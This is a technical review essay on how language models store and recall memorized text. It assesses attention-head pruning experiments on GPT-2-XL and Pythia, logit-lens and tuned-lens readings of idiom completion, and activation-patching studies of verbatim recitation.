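With the WikiText gates, GPT-2-XL lost 91.5% of its recitations, while its perplexity on a separate part of WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Perplexity also improved slightly in Pythia 2.8B (from 7.56 to 7.32) and Pythia 6.9B (from 6.90 to 6.73). With the LAMBADA gates, accuracy on LAMBADA stayed within about half a percentage point of the original in all three models.

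In the longest test, where the prefix and the continuation each had 50 tokens, GPT-2-XL still recited 1,103 of 4,800 passages (23%), compared with 6% at 16 tokens. A longer prefix may give the remaining heads more information, or passages that pass the 50-token test may be more strongly memorized.

The starting figure for the Pythia models looks too high. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro drew their passages from a public list of sequences that had passed a 32-token test, and they report that the unpruned models recited all 20,000 at every length. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* sampled the same list and could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the sequences, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. But even if Pythia 2.8B recited only 16,000 passages before pruning, a fall to 2,875 would still be an 82% reduction.

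### What the random control shows

Removing random heads suppressed recitation about as well as removing the chosen ones, but it badly damaged the models. GPT-2-XL's perplexity on WikiText rose to 146.82, and the two Pythia models' perplexity rose from about 7 to 18.30 and 17.20. GPT-2-XL's accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 61% to 20%. Models this damaged would fail to recite whether or not the removed heads were involved in recall.

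The control therefore shows that the gates protected performance on the benchmark, but not that they found heads with a special role in memorization. The effect on recitation depended mostly on how many heads were removed, so Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's claim that the identity of the removed heads matters as much as their number holds for the model's general ability but not for recitation.

At least one row of the GPT-2-XL control is also probably wrong. Its random counts are identical for both benchmarks at all three lengths (140, 330 and 910), although the researchers removed 729 random heads in one case and 558 in the other. Averages over different random sets are unlikely to match by chance. The Pythia counts differ between the benchmarks.

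A more serious gap is that the researchers checked each pruned model only on the benchmark they had used to choose its heads. They don't report perplexity on the Pile or OpenWebText, where the memorized passages come from. Gates tuned on Wikipedia articles could remove heads that the model needs for web forms, legal notices or code. Even slight damage of that kind could stop the model from reciting most passages exactly, as with the single head in Pythia 1B.

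### Could a single memory head still exist?

The two benchmarks led to different sets of heads, and removing either set suppressed recall. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is spread across the attention heads. Their result counts against a single memory head, such as the one some researchers see in head 2 of layer 1 in GPT-Neo 125M, but less strongly than it first appears, because they don't report how far the two sets overlap. In GPT-2-XL, the sets contain 729 and 558 of the model's 1,200 heads, so they must share at least 87, and the shared heads could include a few that are indispensable.

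The random removals in the Pythia models are better evidence on this point. The LAMBADA control for Pythia 2.8B removed 24% of the heads, so a random set would leave any particular head in place about three times in four. If recall depended on one head, the model should still have recited about 15,000 of the 20,000 passages on average, but it recited 7,326. Losing a single memory head can't account for this result, so either recall needs many heads or the general damage was enough to stop it.

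*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* also points to a difference between small and large models. The researchers searched just three attention layers in each model for a single crucial head, and found one only in Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. In the larger models these layers were higher up, which led the researchers to suggest a more refined mechanism with several copies.

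However, zeroing a small, well-chosen set of individual weights stopped recall in the larger models too, up to Pythia 2.8B, with little effect on other text. So recall may involve many heads and still be disrupted by changing a tiny fraction of the network.

Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, also removed individual weights, but chose those closest to zero. They tested Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. Pruning only the attention layers reduced recitation the most, but also harmed general performance the most. In Pythia 12B, it lowered the share of passages recited from 2.2% to 0.8% and raised perplexity from 7.42 to 10.79. Pruning across all layers lowered the share to 1.4% and raised perplexity to 8.20. These figures are noisy, because the unpruned Pythia 410M recited about 1.5% of passages in one set of tests and 0.5% in another. *Analyzing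 Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) describes a coarser intervention, bypassing whole attention blocks.

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports a contrasting result in image generators. The researchers ranked heads by how strongly they control the content of the image, then suppressed three heads in each of the first four cross-attention layers. Suppressing the top three greatly weakened the reproduction of training images, while suppressing three random heads had a moderate effect and suppressing the bottom three had very little. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not rank heads by their effect on recall, so their experiment could not have revealed a small group of especially influential heads in a language model.

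### Sharper attention and larger margins

To explain their result, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compared the internal activity of GPT-2-XL and Pythia 2.8B on memorized and non-memorized passages, before and after pruning with the WikiText gates.

The researchers first counted how often a head is saturated, meaning that it puts more than 95% of its attention on one position. Saturation was 40% more frequent on memorized text than on other text in Pythia 2.8B, and 76% more frequent in GPT-2-XL. Different heads also focused on the same position more often on memorized text. Finally, the researchers measured the gap between the two highest logits at each generated token. In Pythia 2.8B, the gap averaged 8.79 on memorized text and 2.01 on other text. A gap of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the second, compared with about 7 times for a gap of 2.01. In GPT-2-XL, the average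 gaps were 7.68 and 2.02.

In the proposed explanation, a saturated head passes on the value vector of a single position almost undiluted. When several heads attend to the same position, their outputs add up in the residual stream and push the memorized token far above its competitors. Removing heads reduces this sum. After pruning, the gap on memorized text fell to 3.60 in Pythia 2.8B and 3.86 in GPT-2-XL, but it barely changed on other text. In Pythia 2.8B, saturation per remaining head also fell, by 32.5% on memorized text and 22.5% on other text.

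These are correlations, as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge, and several have simpler explanations. The most important correlation involves the logit gap, which they averaged over the tokens each model generated. Once a pruned model departs from the memorized passage, it generates ordinary text, where the gap is small. If Pythia 2.8B kept its full gap of 8.79 on a quarter of the tokens and had the ordinary gap of 1.86 on the rest, the average would be 3.59, almost exactly the reported value. The smaller gap could therefore be a result of failed recitation instead of its cause. Measuring the gap while feeding both models the correct passage would distinguish between these explanations.

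The comparison also lacks a control for predictability. The memorized passages are, by definition, ones where the model predicts every next token correctly, and many are boilerplate or contain repeated phrases. Attention might be just as sharp, and the logit gap just as large, on predictable text that the model has never seen. The researchers leave a comparison with equally predictable text to future work.

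Saturation is also rare. If the count for Pythia 2.8B covers all 20,000 passages, each head saturates about 1.1 times per memorized passage and 0.8 times per non-memorized one. More saturation automatically creates more agreement, because more pairs of saturated heads can agree. If four heads saturate at some point in ordinary text and seven in memorized text, roughly the ratio in GPT-2-XL, the number of pairs rises from 6 to 21 without any coordination. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro raise a similar concern about the drop in agreement after pruning.

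Their figures for attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, raise another doubt. The average per head in Pythia 2.8B jumps from 2.08 to 3.65 after pruning, which they attribute to the effect of the missing heads on later layers. Yet the total over all heads rises only from 2,130 to 2,290, despite the removal of 396 heads. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, even a head that spread its attention perfectly evenly throughout a 100-token passage, the longest in the prefix tests, would average only 3.64, slightly below the reported figure. The total may still include the switched-off heads, in which case the true average rose only to about 2.24.

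#### Agreement on the first token

The researchers don't report which shared position the saturated heads attend to. It may often be the first token of the prompt, which attracts a lot of attention in most language models whatever the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) study this pattern, called an attention sink, in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured it in the smallest GPT-2 on 40-token samples of prose, mathematics and code. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of the sample gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. This hardly changed when Ran-Milo and colleagues erased the identity of the first token, so the sink depends on the token's position rather than its identity.

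Heads that all attend mostly to the first position are therefore not necessarily retrieving anything about the passage, though they can still be important to the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that many of the heads whose removal mattered most in Pythia models were attention sinks, and excluded these before interpreting the rest. A simple check would be to count saturated heads again without the first position. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) provides a suitable measure, the share of heads whose attention to a given position exceeds a threshold.

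### Attention heads as memories in theory

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro base their account partly on mathematical results about attention. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, one attention layer with $H$ heads can learn arbitrary outputs for at least

$$T = H\left(\min(n, d_h) - 1\right) + 1$$

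inputs, where $n$ is the number of tokens in each input and $d_h$ is the number of entries in a head's query. With 32 tokens and 64 entries, four heads are guaranteed a capacity of 125 inputs and eight heads 249. Networks that the researchers trained on artificial data did better, learning about 550 and 1,300.

Capacity grows with the number of heads, as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro say, but saturation plays almost the opposite role to the one they describe. In the proof, each head handles its own group of inputs and saturates on the inputs handled by earlier heads. Its attention on those earlier inputs stays fixed on one position, so adjusting the head for its own group doesn't disturb what the others have learned. The trained networks were consistent with the proof, since most heads saturated on most inputs but nearly every input had at least one head that did not. Similarly, *A Capacity-Based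 Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a proof that a one-layer, one-head transformer can memorize with ordinary softmax attention but not when all the attention must go to a single position.

Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2024), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, studied a case closer to language, in which the model associates a series of tokens with the token that follows. They raised the guaranteed capacity of one layer to $Hd_h + d$ associations, where $d$ is the size of the residual stream. A GPT-2-XL layer has 25 heads with 64 entries each and a residual stream of 1,600, so its guaranteed capacity is 3,200 associations. Some setting of the weights can store that many in a network without feed-forward layers, but training a complete transformer may lead to a different arrangement. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers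 via Associative Memories*, proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts either in its value matrices or in its feed-forward layer.

Recall can also depend on many heads even if none of them stores the text. In a one-layer model that Nguyen and colleagues trained on random sequences, each of the 16 heads attended mostly to a few fixed positions. Together, the heads gave the feed-forward layer enough information to identify the sequence. Models trained with attention disabled failed to learn the sequences. If GPT-2-XL works in a similar way, removing 729 heads would leave the stored text in place but take away much of the information needed to find it.

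## At what depth in the network is the next memorized word settled?

The best-known study of this question, *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), used the last words of English idioms instead of whole paragraphs. It found that in GPT-2 large, the memorized word becomes a leading candidate by about layer 20 of 36 and gains most of its probability after that. The researchers conclude that the model retrieves memorized text in its early layers, but layer 20 is past the middle of the network, and predictions for ordinary text develop similarly across the layers.

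### Why idioms?

The prefix test can count a passage as memorized when the model has merely guessed it. Haviv and colleagues wanted texts for which a correct prediction would be good evidence of memory. They split each text into a prompt and a target, the last word, and set two criteria. The target must be the only correct ending, whatever the context. The prompt must also be irreducible, meaning that removing or changing any part of it makes other endings possible.

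Most sentences fail these criteria. For example, "To get there fast, you can take this" could end with "route", "train" or "advice". "Crying over spilt" passes. A model that relied only on meaning could just as well predict "wine" or "juice", so predicting "milk" suggests that it has stored the phrase. "It's raining cats and" has only one correct ending but fails the second criterion, since "cats" alone is enough to suggest "dogs".

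The researchers collected idioms from three existing datasets and a website. They dropped idioms of fewer than four words, such as "break a leg", because their prompts have many possible endings. They also dropped idioms that most of four language models could complete from only part of the prompt, and idioms whose ending was too close in meaning to a word in the prompt, such as "boys will be boys". The filters removed 55.7% of the collection, mostly because the idioms were too short, and left 814, including "make a mountain out of a molehill".

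An idiom counted as memorized if the model correctly predicted the first token of its last word. GPT-2 medium had memorized 364 of the 814 idioms and GPT-2 large 392. Two sizes of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, had memorized 230 and 305. The researchers compared the memorized idioms with those each model failed to complete and with Wikipedia prompts of similar length.

### Reading a prediction partway through the network

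A transformer normally applies its output matrix only after the last layer. But every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a researcher can apply the matrix to the vector at any layer, as if the network ended there:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h^{\ell})$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ is the residual vector after layer $\ell$ at the last position of the prompt, $E$ is the output matrix, and $p^{\ell}$ gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This method is called the logit lens. Haviv and colleagues took the token the model finally predicts and recorded its probability and rank at each layer, with rank 0 for the most probable token.

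A word's rank can improve long before its probability does. This example uses invented logits for the prompt "crying over spilt" and a five-word vocabulary.

| Word | Logit, early layer | Logit, middle layer | Logit, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| water | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| wine | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ink | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| milk | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| **Rank of "milk"** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
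| **Probability of "milk"** | 16% | 26% | 85% |

By the middle layer, "milk" has risen from last place to first, but its probability has increased by only ten percentage points. Most of the increase comes in later layers, when its rank can no longer improve. In a real vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a word can rank first with a much lower probability because the rest is spread over so many other tokens.

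### Candidate promotion and confidence boosting

In GPT-2 large, the final word of a memorized idiom starts at an average rank of about 3,000. Its rank falls until layer 20, while its probability stays below 0.1. Haviv and colleagues call this phase candidate promotion. In the next phase, confidence boosting, the probability rises steeply and ends above 0.6. On Wikipedia text and on idioms that the model fails to complete, the final probability is only about 0.2, and the two phases are harder to tell apart. The other three models show the same general pattern.

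The researchers repeated the test on GPT-2 medium with 17,855 factual statements, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French", from a dataset that leaves out easily guessed facts. The model completed 786 correctly. Again the word neared the top of the ranking before its probability rose, which happened quickly from about layer 16 of 24. But in the last two layers, the average probability dropped from 0.62 to 0.21. Haviv and colleagues attribute the drop to statements with several acceptable endings, since 82 of the 100 they checked had more than one correct continuation among the top five. The last layers can still change a prediction considerably after it appears to be settled.

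A single process could produce both phases. Suppose a word's logit rises by one unit per layer while its competitors' logits stay the same. If the word's probability is $p$, its odds $p/(1-p)$ then grow by a factor of $e$ at each layer. The probability takes about seven layers to go from 0.01% to 10%, but fewer than three more to reach 60%. During the first seven layers, the word's rank improves while its probability seems hardly to move. The later rise could be steep simply because the model ends up certain, and it can be more certain about an idiom with only one correct ending than about ordinary text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured large gaps between the top two logits on memorized passages. These gaps are consistent with a steep late rise, but they don't show that it is a separate phase.

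Individual idioms also differed widely from the average ranks. When the researchers sorted GPT-2 medium's memorized idioms into seven groups, the largest, with 55% of the idioms, started at a low rank and so needed little promotion. The average initial rank of about 6,000 must come mainly from the other 45%. On a scale that runs into the thousands, an average rank of 20 looks like zero, although 20 other words are still ahead. On a logarithmic scale, the initial difference between memorized and other text was much smaller. Probability rose more consistently across the groups and ended above 0.5 in all of them.

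Haviv and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell memorized idioms from non-memorized ones, where guessing would be right half the time. These are the accuracies for the two GPT-2 models:

| Information given to the classifier | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|
| Rank at every layer | 63.2% | 59.5% |
| Probability at every layer | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| Probability at the last layer only | 79.5% | 83.3% |

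The ranks, which define candidate promotion, separate memorized from non-memorized idioms poorly. In GPT-2 large, adding the probabilities at all the earlier layers improves the classifier by only 0.7 percentage points over using the final probability alone. Because "non-memorized" here means that the model gave the wrong answer, the classifier may be detecting confidence in a correct answer more than a distinctive process of recall.

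### Switching off feed-forward neurons

To test the role of each layer directly, Haviv and colleagues switched off parts of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 medium. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum of contributions from its neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \sum_{j} m_j v_j, \qquad m_j = f(h \cdot k_j)$$

The vector $k_j$ determines which inputs activate neuron $j$, $f$ is the non-linear function, and $v_j$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation $m_j$. Each layer has 4,096 neurons. The researchers ran the model on 100 memorized idioms. In up to three consecutive layers at a time, they zeroed either the ten largest contributions or all the others.

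Zeroing all but the ten largest had the strongest effect near the input. In the first layer it changed every prediction, and in layers 2 to 4 it lowered the correct word's rank by about 60 places. The effect fell steeply over the first ten layers and more slowly after that. In the upper layers the correct word nearly always remained ranked first, although its probability fell by up to 33%. Haviv and colleagues take this to confirm that recall depends on the lower layers.

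But they ran the test only on memorized idioms, and ordinary text also depends heavily on the first layer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed whole layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and tested them on random text from the Pile. The models' predictions collapsed without the first layer, whereas removing a single middle layer did little harm. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as almost an extension of the embedding, so removing it gives the rest of the network input unlike any it was trained on. The damage to idioms in the first layer therefore doesn't show that the layer stores them. The gradual decline over the next nine layers is more informative, but it also needs to be compared with ordinary text.

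The result for the upper layers may not apply to paragraphs either. Exact recitation fails at the first wrong token, so a layer that has little effect on predicting a single word can still be necessary for reciting a passage.

### How reliable are the intermediate readings?

Training fits the output matrix to the last layer's output vectors. Earlier layers may represent the same information differently, in which case the logit lens decodes it incorrectly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the input token.

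The failure on GPT-Neo matters most here because Stoehr and colleagues studied memorized paragraphs in GPT-Neo 125M. In one example from the larger GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. At most layers of that model, the average distribution over tokens differed from the final one by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

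Belrose and colleagues correct for this with the tuned lens, which adjusts the vector before the usual reading:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}\,h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

They train a separate matrix $A_{\ell}$ and vector $b_{\ell}$ for each layer to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Both lenses also apply the model's final normalization, which the formula of Haviv and colleagues leaves out. Without normalization, the probabilities depend on the length of the residual vector. Doubling its length leaves all the ranks unchanged but concentrates more probability on the top tokens, so probabilities from different layers may not be comparable.

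The choice of lens can change the result. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied GPT-2-XL and three models with about seven to eight billion weights. In early layers, most of the top predictions were uncommon tokens when read with the logit lens, but very common ones when read with the tuned lens. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Gupta and colleagues interpret these early predictions as rough guesses, and found that later layers replace about 80% of them. They consider the early logit-lens readings untrustworthy, which casts some doubt on the initial ranks in the idiom study.

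Even an accurate logit lens reading shows only what information is present at a layer, not what the model will output or what it uses internally (*PatchLens*, 2026). Later layers may overwrite the top-ranked word, or rely on information that never ranks at the top. The tuned lens, by contrast, may make information readable before the model itself has turned it into a prediction.

Gupta and colleagues checked the tuned lens with an experiment that does not depend on it. They took the internal state of a model that was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted that state at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. With an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The tuned lens predicted the depth of this switch well in three of the four models,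 but not in Llama 3 8B. These results support using the tuned lens for some tasks, but none of the tests involved reciting memorized text.

### Is layer 20 of 36 early?

Layer 20 is 56% of the way through GPT-2 large. That would still be early if ordinary words usually became leading candidates much later, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens to ordinary text, they found little progress towards the final prediction until about halfway through the network. The probability of a memorized idiom's last word also begins to rise at roughly that point.

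The depth depends heavily on the type of word. Gupta and colleagues found that determiners, such as "the", first became the top prediction at around layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20, or 63% of the depth. Many idioms end in such words, like "milk" or "molehill", so 56% of the depth would be only slightly earlier than normal. The comparison is rough because the models and lenses differ.

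A stricter definition puts ordinary predictions later. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, defines a token's settling layer as the earliest layer from which the top prediction no longer changes:

$$\ell^{*} = \min\{\ell : \hat{v}^{(\ell')} = \hat{v}^{(\mathrm{last})} \ \text{for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}$$

Here $\hat{v}^{(\ell)}$ is the top token at layer $\ell$. If the top tokens at six successive layers are "the", "wine", "milk", "wine", "milk" and "milk", then "milk" is first the top token at the third layer but settles only at the fifth.

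Hu applied this measure to six open models with 7 to 21 billion weights. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled at 87% of the depth. Haviv and colleagues' figure for memorized idioms in GPT-2 large is earlier, but it marks when the average rank came close to zero, which can happen well before a word settles. Early settling also doesn't always involve memory. In one of Hu's runs, Llama 3.1 8B fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens in 2,048. Such text is easy to predict from what the model has just written, which may be one reason for Llama's 33%.

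#### Recognizing a phrase before predicting a word

There is better evidence that models recognize familiar phrases early. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) compared the internal state of Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, after "That was a piece of cake" with its state after "That was easy". By layer 4, the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) was about 0.6. For altered versions such as "That was a slice of cake", it stayed below about 0.45. In layers 0 to 2, attention heads combined information from the idiom's words, and the figurative meaning emerged in the next few layers. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) reports that early feed-forward layers retrieve the figurative meaning in several models.

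In Gomes's experiment, however, the model is given the whole idiom. Interpreting "a piece of cake" as "easy" is different from predicting "cake" after "a piece of". A model could identify a familiar phrase in its first few layers and still need many more layers to predict the next word.

The same distinction applies to other evidence for the lower layers. Stoehr and colleagues found that memorized passages have a larger share of their gradient in the lower layers, and *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that memorized passages are most sensitive to weight changes in those layers throughout training. Both results show where small changes to the weights matter most, but the network may settle the word in much later layers that depend on those weights.

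### From one word to a passage

A paragraph requires many predictions, and the depth needed may change from one token to the next. Gupta and colleagues found this even in short factual answers. In Pythia 6.9B, the first token of a correct three-token answer became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", for example, "City" is easy to predict. The averages come from different numbers of prompts (409, 846 and 924), so some of the difference may be due to the choice of facts. Later tokens in a paragraph will not necessarily all be easy either, because several continuations are often plausible.

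*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models settle on an answer at earlier layers when they have memorized a mathematics problem. It used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the ten digits at the start of the answer in four models with seven to eight billion weights. The models tended to favor particular digits at earlier layers on problems whose text they could complete word for word than on newer problems. However, the two sets of problems came from different competitions and collections, so the newer problems may simply have been harder.

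In a second experiment, He et al. controlled for difficulty by testing the same problems before and after fine-tuning a model on them. They had already trained a detector on these layer-by-layer patterns and left it unchanged throughout. The share of problems it flagged as memorized rose from 2.2% to 45.1%, while the share the model could complete exactly rose from 17.8% to 78.5%. Exposure to the problems evidently changed how the answer formed, though the detector still missed more than half of them.

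The evidence that this change occurs early is weaker. Using only the first third of the layers, the detector had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of memorized problems found, of 68.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 64.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Using all the layers, it scored 95.2% and 88.9%. A detector that flagged every problem would score 67% if half of them were memorized, so the early layers alone may have provided little useful information. The study also measured the first digit of an answer rather than recitation of the problem.

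Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, come closest to a layer-by-layer reading of memorized passages. They applied the logit lens to models from six families with public training data, including Pythia and three generations of OLMo, using prefixes and continuations of 32 tokens each. For both memorized and unmemorized text, the probability rose gradually in the early layers and then jumped in the later ones. They conclude that the late jump is mainly a general part of producing output, which counts against confidence boosting as a special sign of recall. Memorized tokens still had a lead in the later layers, often of more than 0.5 in probability, and became highly predictable well before the final layer.

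Like the comparison of logit gaps, this comparison doesn't control for how predictable the text is. In the study, a passage counts as unmemorized only if the model got all 32 tokens wrong, which exaggerates the contrast. About three-quarters of the passages that the Pythia models memorized were code, mathematics or other highly structured text.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the early layers prepare the information needed for recall and the later layers turn it into probabilities. To support this, they added random noise to the first layer's output and found that the internal states partly recovered in later layers, but less so for memorized passages. This shows that memorized passages are more sensitive to a disturbance near the input, but not at which layer the network settles the next word, since noise in the first layer affects every later layer.

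An average over a whole passage can also hide the tokens that matter most. In the newsletter example, the model has to produce "TIME" after "via email from", where many other names would fit. Later it writes "You can unsubscribe at any time". Even a model that had never seen the newsletter could easily guess "time" after "at any". If memorized text follows the pattern Gupta and colleagues found, the network will settle these two words at quite different depths.

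## Is a memorized paragraph stored behind a single internal state?

A model could recite a memorized paragraph in two ways. The prefix might put the network into a state that contains or points to the whole passage, which the model then writes out. Or the prefix might determine only the first few tokens, and the model would predict each later token mostly from the ones it has just written. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* is the main attempt to distinguish these possibilities. Its results favor the second and make it unlikely that a single state in the prefix controls every later token. They don't rule out that recitation depends on several interchangeable states, or on information about the passage that the network copies forward as it writes.

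### Two models that differ in a few passages

When a model reproduces part of its training text, it may have been able to write some of the words without having seen them there. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, a plain-language account of the study, reports that Pythia 6.9B correctly continued a list of liver enzymes that occurs once in its training text, but so did a copy of the model saved before it had seen the list. To find out how much of a recitation comes from memory, researchers need a second model that never saw the passage, and training one from scratch is expensive.

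Huang, Yang and Potts instead took a Pythia model saved partway through training and trained two copies of it further. The control model trained on the next stretch of the original data. The treatment model trained on the same data in the same order, except that a few new passages replaced ordinary examples at regular intervals. Any difference between the two models therefore comes from the inserted passages.

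The researchers collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from material published after 2020, when the Pile's text ends. The passages included news reports, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, quotations from novels and code in three new programming languages. None shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. Each training run included four to ten of the passages, which made up less than 0.04% of its data. The 160M model saw each passage 40 times before the main memorization test, and the 2.8B model saw it 20 times.

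Comparing the paired treatment and control models shows how much of a recitation is ordinary prediction. In 120 passages that the 160M treatment model had memorized, the control model also predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly. This comparison would not have been possible with passages that were already in the training text, because there would have been no control model.

The continued training used shorter texts than the original training (256 tokens instead of 2,048) and smaller batches, so each inserted passage influenced an update more than it normally would.

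Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea on a larger scale in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights from scratch, with and without inserted texts, and randomly chose how many times each text occurred, from 0 to 256. In an ordinary corpus, it is difficult to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it is simple or because it is frequent. Random assignment solves this problem. The models are public, so other researchers could repeat the internal tests on the 8-billion-weight pair, which is 50 times the size of the 160M models.

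### Replacing one state in the prefix

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts used activation patching to find out what a memorized token depends on. Their main example is the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel. Pythia 6.9B can write the whole sentence from the prefix "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of", according to the notes published with the paper's code.

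Suppose the model has reached "perfectly normal," and the next token should be "thank". The researchers choose one prefix token, such as "Dursley", and one layer. They run the model on a random text from the Pile and record the residual vector at the same position and layer. Then they put this vector in place of the original one and let the model predict the next token:

$$h_j^{k}(x) \leftarrow h_j^{k}(r), \qquad j \le n$$

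Here $h_j^{k}(x)$ is the residual vector at token $j$ after layer $k$ when the model reads text $x$, $r$ is the random text, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the prefix. If the model no longer writes "thank", that state mattered; otherwise, the model did not need it. The researchers repeated this test for every prefix token and every layer.

The words already written stay in the input throughout, so the test measures only whether the prefix still directly influences the model once the input also contains "perfectly normal,", not whether the model would have produced those words without the prefix.

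For each location $l$, meaning one prefix token at one layer, let $p_l$ be the share of replacements after which the model still writes the memorized token. The dependency score of the $t$-th token in the continuation is then

$$d_t = 1 - \min_{l \in L} p_l$$

where $L$ is the set of all locations. A score of 1 means that at least one replacement always destroys the prediction, and a score of 0 means that none ever does. This example uses invented numbers for four locations and three tokens of the continuation.

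| Replaced state | "number" survives | "thank" survives | "much" survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dursley", middle layer | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| "Dursley", last layer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "of", middle layer | 20% | 95% | 100% |
| "of", last layer | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| **Dependency score** | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

This formula uses a minimum where the preprint has a maximum, because the maximum must be an error. No attention head comes after the last layer, so replacing the last-layer state of "Dursley" can't affect any later prediction, and $p_l$ is always 100% there. With a maximum, every token would therefore score 0. But according to the preprint, the model computes the first token directly from the last-layer state of the last prefix token, so that token always scores 1, which is only possible with a minimum.

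A second formula, which counts the locations a token depends on, has a similar problem. As printed, it counts every location where the token survives more than 10% of the time, so "thank" would depend on all four locations in the table, including the two that make no difference. The version that fits the text counts the locations where a replacement destroys the prediction more than 10% of the time:

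$$N_t = \sum_{l \in L} \mathbb{1}\left[\,1 - p_l > 0.1\,\right]$$

By this count, "thank" depends on one location, the middle-layer state of "Dursley".

### What the later tokens depend on

The researchers applied the test to 50 inserted passages in the 160M treatment models. (They give the insertion rate as one in 10 million examples, but the training data contained only about 2 million, so they probably meant one in 10,000.) They then checked the pattern on 50 passages that Pythia 6.9B had memorized from the Pile.

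In both models, many memorized tokens did not depend on any single state in the prefix, and the share that depended on one fell as the continuation went on. Distance explains only part of this. In the Harry Potter sentence, "thank" depends on "Dursley", more than a dozen words earlier, but the next word, "you", depends only on "thank", and "much" depends on "thank" and "very". Many words could follow "perfectly normal,", so the model needs information about which text it is reciting. After "thank you very", hardly any word except "much" is possible.

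Other tokens depended on tokens they were grammatically related to. The object of a verb depended on the verb, and a closing parenthesis on the opening one. In passages without a clear structure, the memorized tokens depended on more of the prefix, particularly its rarer tokens. Stoehr and colleagues had found an attention head that favors rare words, but they had not shown that recitation depends on it. Here the replacements did change the output, which strengthens the case that rare words cue recitation, at least in text that grammar does little to predict.

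Huang, Yang and Potts conclude that the model memorizes information about only some of the tokens and fills in the rest by ordinary prediction. This explains the word "much" well, but may not explain every token that doesn't depend on the prefix. The control model could predict only a quarter of the memorized tokens. If more than a quarter don't depend on the prefix, the model must recall some of them from memory triggered by the words it has just written, as when each phrase prompts the next. The researchers made the two measurements on different sets of passages, so the number of such tokens is unknown.

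When a token did depend on the prefix, the dependence often ran through what the researchers call the middle layers. In the 160M model, which has 12 layers numbered from zero, such tokens still depended on an average of one location at layer 4. The link from "Dursley" to "thank" appears at layer 9 of a 32-layer model, so both layers are only about a third of the way up their models.

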